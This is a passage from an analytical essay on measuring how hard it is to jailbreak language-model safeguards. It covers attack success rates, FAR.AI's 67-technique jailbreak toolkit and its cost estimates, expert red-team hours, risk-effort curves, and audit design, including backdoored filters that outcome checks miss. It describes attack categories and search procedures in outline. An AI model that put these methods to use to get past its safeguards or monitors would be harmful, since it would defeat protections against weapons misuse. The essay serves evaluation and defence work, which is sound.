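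The protection did not carry over well to other attacks. The researchers trained each defender against one of three published methods: PAIR, in which an AI model rewrites requests; Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation; and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks automatically. Each defender still failed at least 10% of the time against methods it had not trained on.

To address this, the researchers trained against several methods at once, using mixtures that included harmless requests so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They tested whether the model refused direct harmful requests, answered harmless ones, and resisted several families of attack. None of the mixtures they tried passed all three tests. A better mixture may exist, but these results suggest that developers can't assume that improving one measure will leave the others unchanged.

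An auditor who checks only two of the three measures may miss the problem. For two of the three possible pairs, the researchers found that audits passed models that were not robust. For example, an audit that omitted attacks would pass a chatbot that refuses plain weapons requests and answers questions about paint but gives way to an unfamiliar type of attack.

The researchers propose reporting all three measures together and adding a "hardened_against" field to model cards that lists the attack families against which the developer has certified that version of the model. If the hardware chain's supplier listed only Crescendo, the chain would know to ask about automated rewriting before relying on a low attack success rate. The field would also discourage companies from presenting success against one family as general robustness.

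Listing only the names of attack families would be easy to misuse, because a company could test a weak version of Crescendo and list the whole family. The field would be more useful if each entry gave the number of attempts and the success rate, along with the success rate for at least one family the developer kept out of training. OpenAI already does something similar when it tests Astra on attackers it did not use for training.

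### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers reply that a full account of their tests would help attackers, and FAR.AI's results partly support them. About 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those that experts assembled. The experts concentrated on a few effective techniques. Publishing the techniques that work best against a model could therefore give a novice much of an expert's advantage until the developer fixed the weakness.

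The proposed card field carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because attackers would look for attack families missing from the list. This might save them weeks against a strong model, but little time against a weak one, since they could try several families with little effort. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing results for families kept out of training but giving their names only to an auditor, in confidence.

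Timm and colleagues show that testers can publish a lot about their tests without handing over working attacks. Their report gives the number of attempts, the definition of success, the success rate for each model and a general description of the techniques. They shared the full transcripts only with the affected companies, and FAR.AI held back some attacks altogether. Attackers can use a published ranking to choose which model to try first. But they could also discover Grok 4.5's weakness themselves by spending about $58, whereas most buyers would never run the test.

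Outside testers also work with developers in private. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes working with most of the leading AI companies for two years, including with OpenAI on GPT-5, to find universal jailbreaks. The team broke every system it tested, although better safeguards made the attacks much harder. Davies could publish both findings without revealing a method.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity. A company that fears a similar response has an incentive to keep a weakness secret even when disclosing it would not help attackers.

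xAI has good reason to withhold the wording of its most successful jailbreak, because publishing it could help attackers. That risk doesn't justify withholding the number of attacks behind the 0.73%. Like the testers' hours in a red-team report, that number would help buyers far more than attackers.

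## Measuring how much it costs to break a safeguard

xAI's 0.73% success rate for attacks on Grok 4.5 doesn't tell a buyer what an attacker would have to spend to get weapons instructions out of the model. The $58 that Timm and colleagues estimated does, at least for one kind of attacker. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Researchers have so far proposed a drop in safety score, a price in dollars, hours of expert work, and a curve of risk against computing effort.

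### The drop in safety under attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures the drop. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call it the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses under attack

The benchmark starts with 1,200 plain prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from hate speech to weapons of mass destruction. A program rewrites each prompt using every technique in a set of widely known jailbreaks, and the same AI judge assesses the responses to the original and rewritten prompts.

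For version 0.5, released in October 2025, Goel's team tested 39 text systems built on open-weight models, without naming them. On average, 79.9% of responses to plain prompts were safe, compared with 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. Every system scored lower under attack. MLCommons converts scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems dropped in grade under attack, 29 by one grade and six by two.

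The grades depend on how a system compares with a reference model. On the published scale, a system can give unsafe responses to 23.1% of prompts and still count as Good, or to 46.3% and count as Fair.

### Small gaps in weak systems

Suppose the hardware chain has to choose between two chatbots:

| | Safe on plain prompts | Safe under attack | Resilience Gap | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 99% | 80% | 19 points | Very Good, falling to Good |
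| Chatbot B | 60% | 55% | 5 points | Fair both times |

Chatbot A's gap is almost four times as large as B's and it drops a grade, but it is still much safer than B under attack. B's gap is small because B was not very safe before the attack. A chatbot that answered every harmful request even without an attack would have a gap of zero.

The same thing happened in the real results. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards (6.4 points) and the lowest safe rate under attack (52.9%). Hate had the largest gap (25.7 points), but its safe rate under attack was above average (63.2%).

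Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before releasing a system. A limit of 10 points would block chatbot A and allow chatbot B. A company could also meet the limit by making its system less safe on plain prompts. A minimum safe rate under attack would avoid both problems. Companies should therefore report the safe rates on plain prompts and under attack, and use the gap only to show how far a test with plain prompts would have misled them.

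Averaging over techniques can also hide a system's weakness to a particular technique. Each technique counts equally in the score, so adding a weak one makes every system look better. Goel's team found that the least effective technique had almost no effect overall, but all but one of the techniques lowered at least one system's safe rate by more than 30 points. In a smaller test of five systems that accept images, one technique always produced unsafe responses from one system and never from another. As with xAI's average, a report should also give the result for the most effective technique. Goel and colleagues state that the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

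### How the judge affects the gap

The AI judge in version 0.5 made many mistakes. When Goel's team tested it on attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe. If it made mistakes at those rates on the 39 systems, a true safe rate of about 81% under attack would have produced the measured 60.1%:

0.81 × (1 − 0.297) + 0.19 × 0.171 ≈ 0.60

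The judge's error rates must be different for plain prompts. If it wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses there too, it could not report a safe rate above 70.3%, but the average was 79.9%. The judge was probably stricter with responses to attack prompts. If so, some of the gap, possibly a large part, comes from the judge rather than the systems. Comparisons between systems under the same attacks are more dependable because the judge treats all the systems alike.

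Goel and colleagues considered this accuracy too low for a finished benchmark, and MLCommons planned a more accurate judge for version 1.0. Maple and colleagues published that version in 2026. Its judge still flagged 38% of safe answers as unsafe, although that figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier 29.7%.

### Building attacks from 67 techniques

The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, estimates what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each model. Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside a story. Another 21, such as a false claim of authority, strengthen an attack. Seventeen change the form of the text, such as by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are scripted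 follow-up messages.

These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests openly state a harmful purpose. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, are technical requests for information that has little legitimate use.

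Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in three stages:

1. It tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 different requests and again required at least half to succeed.
3. It ran the survivors on all 72 requests and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

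An answer counted as a success only if automated graders judged it helpful to the attacker, relevant to the request, and specific enough to contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. The team checked the graders against human judgments of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the leaderboard is more likely to undercount jailbreaks than overcount them.

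### Two prices for the same jailbreak

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total cost of testing the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. There were 63, so the total was about $3,700. This average is hard to interpret as the cost to an attacker, who needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it.

Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second price. They imagine an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, runs about 100 tests on any that look promising, and stops at the first to pass. The expected cost is:

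c × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × D

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Average price of one attempt, from the developer's charges for using the model |
| s | Share of combinations that pass the eight-request screen |
| n | Number of combinations in the pool |
| W | Number expected to pass both checks, after a discount for unreliable ones |
| D | Correction for near-duplicates: 1 if the successful combinations are all distinct, higher if they are variations on one idea |

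The 95 is the number of extra attempts needed, after the first eight, to reach the 103 that confirm a jailbreak. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 5% of combinations pass the screen. The attacker then makes an average of 12.75 attempts per combination, which costs about 26 cents. If one combination in 100 passes both checks and D is 2, the expected cost is $51.

For chemical weapons requests to Grok 4.5, the screen reduces the attacker's expected cost from $719 to $102.

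| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Average spending per universal jailbreak | Expected cost of the first one, outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | $58 | $102–$206, depending on the domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $278 | $307–$581, depending on the domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |

The second column is a good test of whether a safeguard is present. The team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any try succeeded. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well, so a buyer relying on this test would have had no reason to prefer either, although only Gemini had universal jailbreaks.

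The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it found a large difference between them on explosives.

The two prices also give different answers for which of Grok's domains is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest, at $24 per jailbreak found, but cyber's expected cost of $206 is the highest of the four domains where Grok had any universal jailbreaks. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, which the expected-cost calculation discounts. The order of the models was the same under both calculations and did not change when the team varied its assumptions.

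### What $14,200 means

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 is a calculated lower bound, not the amount the team spent on failed attacks. When no combination succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with about 3, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of successes when none appear. The 3/n rule for failed attacks uses the same reasoning. The team concludes with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

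They report this figure for all 12 combinations of model and domain where they found nothing, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as those of the other two models. The figure also applies only to attackers who search this pool at random.

The prices don't include the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues consider them useful for comparing how hard different models are to break, but not for estimating what an attacker without their tools would pay. The prices also don't account for reuse. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the cost per person is $14.20.

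A price also doesn't reflect how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work. Anthropic has noted that no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed one.

### What an expert changed

One experienced red-teamer assembled all 500 expert-guided combinations. The red-teamer had to spread them evenly across the 23 core techniques but could choose what to add to each technique. They did not tailor the combinations to any particular model.

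The expert needed about 1.3 combinations per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 2.2 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 16 and 56 for the random search. The published prices cover only the random search, so they overstate what testing would cost someone with the expert's experience. A fair estimate for a novice who hired an expert would have to include the expert's pay.

Expert guidance mostly made attacks stronger where the models were already weak. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. For these two models, a low-effort random search therefore predicted well where an expert would succeed most often, but it greatly underestimated the expert's success rate.

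### A minimum standard

Deciding how robust a model needs to be is hard because it depends on who might attack the model and how much harm they could do. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards avoids this question by basing its requirement on attacks that other companies' models already resist. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get dangerous help from the model in the five domains.

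Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, since an attacker can break the model with techniques that its competitors have learned to stop. Passing is much weaker evidence of strong safeguards because the test leaves out adaptive attacks, which can be especially effective against them. The team judged these attacks too expensive to run on so many requests. A pass shows that a model resists a large static test, but Timm and colleagues say it does not guarantee that the model is secure.

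The leaderboard also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible result. Anthropic's systems blocked every plain harmful request to Fable 5 before the model began to answer. A good filter and an overly strict one would both produce this result.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute records how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who works there, gave three comparisons in a talk published in December 2025:

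| What differed | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful content | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference between the two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the figure comes from only two models, and the Institute specifies that it concerns biological misuse.

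The team broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes because it already knew a public attack that worked. For the newer model, it had to find one. The increase in time therefore reflects both that the old attack stopped working and that new ones were hard to find. A developer could have achieved part of that increase just by blocking one well-known jailbreak.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose that a team is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work and that two models are equally hard to break. The chance that the search on one particular model takes at least r times as long as the search on the other is:

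1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the formula gives a chance of 1/43, or about 2%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but two searches are too few to show whether the newer model is 10, 40 or 100 times harder to break. For the comparison between companies, where r is 10, the chance is about 9%. These calculations are rough because a real team learns as it works. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It would be more precise if several teams attacked each model separately.

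Expert hours are at least easy to understand. Seven hours is more worrying than "40-fold improvement" suggests, because it is less than a working day for one specialist and the resulting jailbreak can be reused until the developer blocks it.

A buyer needs to measure robustness even when choosing the most capable model. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. According to Davies, capability scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. He attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers.

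### Curves of risk against effort

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots how an attacker's chance of success grows with effort, whereas a figure in hours or dollars reduces an attack to one number. The horizontal axis shows the average number of arithmetic operations the attack has used per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which it has succeeded. Each curve is a lower bound on V(b), the success rate of the best attack within a compute budget b.

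The team estimates that running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, where tokens are the words and word fragments it processes. A 7-billion-parameter model processing 200 tokens therefore uses about 2.8 trillion operations.

Counting tries would hide large differences in computing power. One try with a ready-made template requires a single response from the model, while one step of the team's gradient search first requires testing 128 altered versions of the attack. In a table that compares both attacks after ten tries, the gradient search will have used far more computing power.

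The team tested ten small open models, with up to ten tries per request. One experiment compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. To succeed on half of the requests, the gradient search needed about 20 trillion operations against the smallest version and about 400 trillion against the largest. The templates needed 8.2 trillion and 22.8 trillion, and they still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest version within ten tries. An attacker who can choose the templates can avoid the extra computation that the gradient search requires, so the successful attack that needs the least computation matters most.

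Even the twentyfold increase in computing overstates how much better the larger model resisted, because most of it came from the model's size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes about 15 times as much computing. To reach a 50% success rate, the attacker needed only about a third more steps. The difference in resistance was clearer over the full ten tries, where the attack succeeded 73% of the time against the larger model and 99% against the smaller one.

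Curves can also cross. Ehghaghi's team compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training:

| Attack | Success within ten tries: original | Success within ten tries: safety-trained | Operations to succeed on half of requests: original | Operations to succeed on half of requests: safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% | 31.3 trillion | 44.8 trillion |
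| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 trillion | 24.5 trillion |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 trillion |

Against the AI that rewrites requests, the original model resisted better at small budgets and the safety-trained one resisted better at large budgets. A company that reported results at only one budget could make either version look better. Against gradient search, the safety-trained version did worse at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because its training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient search produces strange strings of text.

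They argue that making attacks expensive could protect a system even if the attacks still succeed. This is plausible for fraud, because a criminal loses money if breaking the system costs more than the fraud brings in. It is less convincing for weapons of mass destruction, because someone who wants to kill thousands of people may spend everything they have. In these experiments, a full gradient search over 200 requests also took only 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or at most about three minutes per request. Making the search take 20 times as long would deter hardly anyone.

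The team did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, or the most advanced commercial models. A company could use the same method on its own product, with the curve showing dollars or hours instead of operations. A buyer could then read off the risk at whatever budget they thought realistic.

### Which attacker, and for how long

These measures assume different attackers, so they can rank the same models differently without any of them being wrong.

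| Measure | Attacker it assumes | What makes it out of date | How easily developers can train to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience Gap | Someone using widely known attacks | Developers block those attacks | Easily, because the attacks are public and the prompts come from a practice set |
| Leaderboard price | Someone with FAR.AI's toolkit who doesn't adapt to responses | New techniques, model updates and changes in the price of using a model | Fairly easily, since the techniques are mostly public, though there are many combinations |
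| Expert hours | Practised specialists who adapt | Specialists improve, or someone publishes a working jailbreak | With difficulty, because the attack changes each time |
| Risk–effort curve | Whoever would use the plotted attack | Better or cheaper attacks | Depends on the attack |

The dollar cost of breaking a safeguard can change while the safeguard stays the same. If xAI halved what it charges to use Grok 4.5, the expected cost of breaking the model would also halve. Expert hours have a similar problem because attackers improve. Davies reports that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. If the team takes seven hours to break a model this year and seven hours to break its successor next year, the successor is probably harder to break.

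Safeguards can also change within weeks. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, after a fix for the cybersecurity jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict it. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so their result of zero applies to the system after the fix and may not hold for the version launched in June.

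Whether training to a test is a problem depends on the test's purpose. FAR.AI wants developers to defend against the combinations in its toolkit, and suggests generating millions of them as data for building safeguards. A minimum standard succeeds if every company meets it, but as more companies meet it, the leaderboard will become less useful for choosing between them. Training against the toolkit may also give little protection against other attacks, as in the experiments behind the "hardened_against" field.

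Using a fixed test together with an adaptive one can reveal whether a developer has mainly blocked the fixed test's attacks. Suppose that a new version of Grok raises the leaderboard price from $58 to more than $14,000, but the same specialists, using the same methods, take no more time than before to break it. xAI would probably have blocked the toolkit's attacks without making the model much harder for a skilled attacker to break.

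## The argument for two separate audit findings

An auditor who has tested the hardware chain's chatbot for presence and then attacked it still has to decide what to write down. One option is a single verdict, such as "weapons safeguards: satisfactory". The case for writing two findings instead has four premises:

1. A constraint can be present and weak.
2. A system can withstand attacks while one of its layers is missing.
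3. Showing that a safeguard is present takes different evidence from showing that a constraint is robust.
4. A missing safeguard and a weak one call for different remedies.

If all four are true, a single verdict hides which fault the system has, and the reader needs to know the fault to decide what to do. The conclusion therefore depends on what people use audits for. One verdict would be enough for a client who only wanted to know whether to launch, but it would not show them what to fix if the answer were no.

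### Present and weak

The clearest evidence that a constraint can be present but weak comes from Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve defences, most of which had done very well in their designers' own tests. In some fields, nobody has looked for this kind of weakness. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reviewed research on protecting young people who use AI and found no paper that tested a safeguard after users had had a chance to adapt to it. This gap is serious because the teenagers these safeguards protect may also try to get around them.

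A critic could accept all this and still deny that there are two questions. V(b) is the chance that the best attack within a budget b succeeds. A plain request is the attack that needs the smallest budget, so V(b) at that budget shows whether the chatbot refuses plain requests. On this view, presence and robustness are two ends of one curve, and the auditor should publish that curve instead of two separate findings.

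Presence includes facts that are not on the curve, although the critic is right about refusals of plain requests. Two chatbots can have identical curves when one has a working filter and the other knows no chemistry, or when one has two working layers and the other has one. These differences will matter as soon as the supplier installs a more knowledgeable model or a layer fails.

A model's resistance to low-effort attempts is also a poor guide to its resistance to higher-effort ones. Some small models refused nearly all plain requests but gave way to simple attack templates. Even an auditor who prefers a single scale has to test at more than one level of effort and record separately which safeguards exist.

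### A missing layer that attacks do not reveal

The production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's screening test, although an early variant of the underlying model, on its own, had almost stopped refusing. Someone who cares only about outcomes might argue that if nobody gets dangerous help, the number of safety layers doesn't matter, and a separate finding on whether the constraint is present is redundant.

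One answer is that an auditor sees only a sample of outcomes. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) studied AI systems in which the researchers had tampered with one component at a time. Judging the outputs could miss the tampering, so the paper recommends also checking the components against a manifest, a list of what the system should contain.

Suppose that someone alters the chatbot's filter so that it lets everything through when a message contains a certain phrase, and that one message in 10,000 contains it. An auditor who tests 1,000 random messages has only this chance of coming across the phrase:

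1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

A more capable judge would not help in the other 90.5% of audits, because every output it receives is normal. Comparing the filter with the approved version would reveal the change immediately. But a manifest covers only components that somebody has declared and measured, and an attacker who can forge it will go undetected.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI agent with a separate component that checks its actions. When the researchers attacked that component, none of the outcome measures they reported would have revealed the bypass.

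Good outcomes can also have causes unrelated to the safeguard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in physical surroundings, therefore uses two measures. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe cases in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm happens, and it is typically lower because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that the guardrail let through.

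Suppose a household robot's guardrail misses 40 of 100 dangerous instructions, and the robot manages to carry out only five of those 40. An owner who counted only the five accidents would credit the guardrail with preventing harm that the robot was too clumsy to cause. Next year's more dexterous robot, with the same guardrail, might carry out 35 of the 40.

Outcomes are what ultimately matter, and an auditor checks whether a constraint is present because this helps predict future outcomes. If a system never changed and the auditor had already seen its every response, the presence finding would be redundant.

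### Better scores and safer systems

Another criticism is that neither finding measures the outcomes people care about. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that better safeguard scores do not show that a deployed system is safer.

In the household robot example, the bypass rate can fall without any drop in accidents. Suppose an improved guardrail catches 20 of the 40 instructions it used to miss, but the robot could not have carried out any of those 20 anyway. The bypass rate halves, and there are still five accidents.

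The review of youth safety cites the safety researcher Leveson's point that a system can work exactly as designed and still be unsafe if its designers built or tested it for a different setting. A filter that handles adults' questions about garden chemicals well may be wrong for a school chatbot.

A company may also offset a safety improvement by taking more risk. If it halves the attack success rate and then relies on that result to release a model that knows far more about weapons, the public could be worse off.

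These are good reasons for auditors not to write "safe" when they mean "hard to break", but they don't justify merging the two findings. "The filter is on" and "twelve beginners could not get past it" are facts about a safeguard. To conclude from them that fewer people will be hurt, a reader needs further facts, such as how many people will try to get past the filter and what they could do without the chatbot. A merged verdict makes that inference harder because the reader no longer knows which fact they are starting from.

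### Evidence that does not transfer

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* states that evidence for one property of a system does not transfer to another. It presents its results as a ledger in which each claim about the agent has its own evidence, verdict and boundary. A claim that the evidence cannot settle either way is marked "unresolved", and the paper insists that this is not a weaker form of "supported".

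Configuration files and delivery logs are evidence of whether the chatbot's filter is present, and failed attacks by capable people are evidence that it is robust. One team could collect both, but testers who have found a way past the website's filter have little reason to check whether the phone app has one, so somebody needs to assign that check separately.

Gathering evidence of robustness has no natural end, because an attacker can always try something else after an inspector has checked every route on a list. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) might seem to make this problem worse, since it presents a mathematical argument that perfect guardrails are impossible in general and that infinitely many errors remain.

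Infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of a million, but they make up only one in a million whole numbers. The paper explains that its result sets no minimum for the average error rate and does not determine how likely or damaging a successful attack is. Measuring these can therefore matter greatly to a decision about deployment.

Testing can stop when the testers have used the budget named in the claim, but that budget may still be more than a small company can afford. For example, a company might claim that an untrained person who spends a weekend on the chatbot has less than a 5% chance of getting working weapons instructions. To support this with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 59 such people to try and all of them to fail, because 0.95^n first falls below 5% at n = 59. At 16 hours each, that is 944 hours of work.

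A cheaper approach is to use a few testers who are much more skilled than the attackers in the claim. This relies on a judgement about skill instead of a statistical argument. If four specialists all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar specialists is 53%, which is nearly useless. The result is reassuring only if there is good reason to think a beginner is far less likely to succeed than a specialist.

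Small companies can also share costs. The supplier of the chatbot's model could commission one thorough test of a standard configuration and give the result to every customer. The hardware chain would then check that it has kept that configuration and pay for attacks only on the parts it has changed. If it can't afford even that, it can complete the presence finding and write "not tested" under robustness, whereas a single verdict of "satisfactory" would hide the omission.

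### Different faults, different repairs

If the filter is missing, an engineer connects it and someone finds out why nobody noticed. If attackers get past an active filter, the company has to collect the successful attacks, retrain or redesign the safeguard, and perhaps restrict who can use the product in the meantime, with no certainty that any of this will work.

Adding another layer does not necessarily fix either fault. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that four of the seven safeguards around their model returned the model's own response to almost every adversarial prompt in a shared set. All four were in place but made almost no difference to these attacks. Extra layers can also make a system refuse more harmless requests. The predicted refusal rate for harmless requests, based on separate measurements of the seven safeguards, was 60%, but the combined system refused 83%. A company that adds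 a layer after every bad result could lose most of its customers and gain little security.

People outside the company also need to know whether a safeguard is missing or can be circumvented. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how US officials improvised after Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public. They feared that people could get around its safeguards and reach the abilities underneath, and they conveyed these concerns informally. A certificate that the safeguards were present would not have helped, because the officials doubted their robustness.

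SecureBio contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier decision to give selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong cyber abilities so that defenders could prepare. It calls that decision an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A published robustness finding that specified the attackers and their budget would have given the officials a specific claim to dispute.

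### A new box to tick

If auditors start to report robustness, buyers may soon ask for "robustness: pass", and suppliers will tune their products to whatever test is used. This would be especially bad for regulators. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that a product team can run a pilot if it distrusts a benchmark, and decide afterwards. A regulator often has to either act after the harm or demand standardised evidence in advance, so it depends more on evidence that others can contest and that holds up when companies optimise for it.

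A supplier may be able to improve its score without changing its product. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that choices about scoring changed the safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did. Rankings were unstable for models in the middle of the range, particularly those with extra training for a specialist field. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well but did much worse on categories that depend on values or context. A score for a rule about weapons, which is concrete, therefore deserves more trust than a score for "manipulative replies".

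This criticism is largely correct, and reporting two findings does not answer it. But a supplier can game a combined verdict more easily, by working on whichever component is easier to improve, usually the constraint's presence.

The way people run the tests offers better protection. Maple and colleagues argue that the organisation behind a benchmark has to govern the choice of attacks, graders and metrics as models and attacks change, and that its measurements should be falsifiable. For an audit of a single chatbot, this could mean fixing the scoring method before the test, keeping some attacks secret from the supplier, and reporting the hours of testing and the number of successful attacks instead of the word "pass". An expiry date on the result also helps, because a supplier that has tuned its product to last year's attacks then has to face new ones.

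### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step procedure for developers, along with a template of questions to answer. The table applies the five steps to the hardware chain's chatbot.

| Step | What the developer does | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements | Says what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes | An untrained person must not get usable weapons instructions in a weekend |
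| Plan the safeguards | Lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards | Trained refusals, a reply filter, account bans and a monthly search for new jailbreaks |
| Document the evidence | Gathers results from red teams, fixed tests and automated attacks, and has third parties gather or assess some of them | Results for the filter alone and for the whole system |
| Plan regular reassessment | Decides how to keep checking as new jailbreaks appear | A new test every three months |
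| Decide | Combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the requirements are met and will stay met | A decision to launch, delay or restrict |

The plan gives an auditor a list of safeguards to look for, and the requirement gives the red team a target. But the AI Security Institute's summary of the steps does not include a separate check that every planned safeguard is running on every route. The third step allows developers to test all the safeguards together or test individual components. A developer who tested them only together could complete the procedure without discovering that the phone app has no filter. An auditor can find such omissions by checking the live system against the plan before the attacks begin.

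The last step has a different problem because the developer makes the decision. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that existing safety frameworks let the developer choose which kinds of risk to consider, how much risk is too much, and whether its own safeguards are good enough. The company under scrutiny therefore also decides which risks society should tolerate. The paper accepts that safeguards on models are necessary and takes no position on how effective they are.

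As a partial answer, the institute says developers should share the justification with third parties for criticism and perhaps publish a redacted version. Reviewers can then find errors in the reasoning, but they cannot stop a launch. Auditors can help by keeping their findings separate from the decision. They can establish that 3 in 12 beginners got past the safeguards, and a regulator can set the acceptable limit.

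### From red-team hours to expected harm

Setting a limit requires some idea of how much harm a given level of robustness allows. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measures of safeguards to use and what thresholds to set. Clymer and colleagues offer one answer, a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level in a particular setting.

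Their hypothetical developer gives red teamers a set of harmful requests representing a route to large-scale harm. For each tester, it plots the hours spent evading the safeguards as a function of the number of requests fulfilled. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

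The next stage, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts this time into harm. The expected damage per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year to cause the harm |
| D | Average damage from a successful attempt |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it |
| f(t) | How the time that people are willing to spend is distributed |

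The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of different lengths. The developer calculates R twice, once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift, the extra harm it causes. (The published formula for a world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently a misprint.)

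Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. If a person makes Q requests per unit of time when nothing blocks them, then:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, somebody using the protected assistant reaches the same chance of success as somebody using the unprotected one, but later.

Suppose that 20 people a year each spend 100 days trying to build a weapon, that each success causes £10 million of damage, and that an unhindered person makes two useful requests a day. If evading the safeguards adds half a day to each request, a person makes only 100 requests in 100 days, which is 50 days' progress at the unhindered rate. The chances of success below are invented.

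| Situation | Chance of success in 100 days | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 0.2 | £2 million | None |
| Unprotected assistant | 6% | 1.2 | £12 million | £10 million |
| Protected assistant | 2% | 0.4 | £4 million | £2 million |

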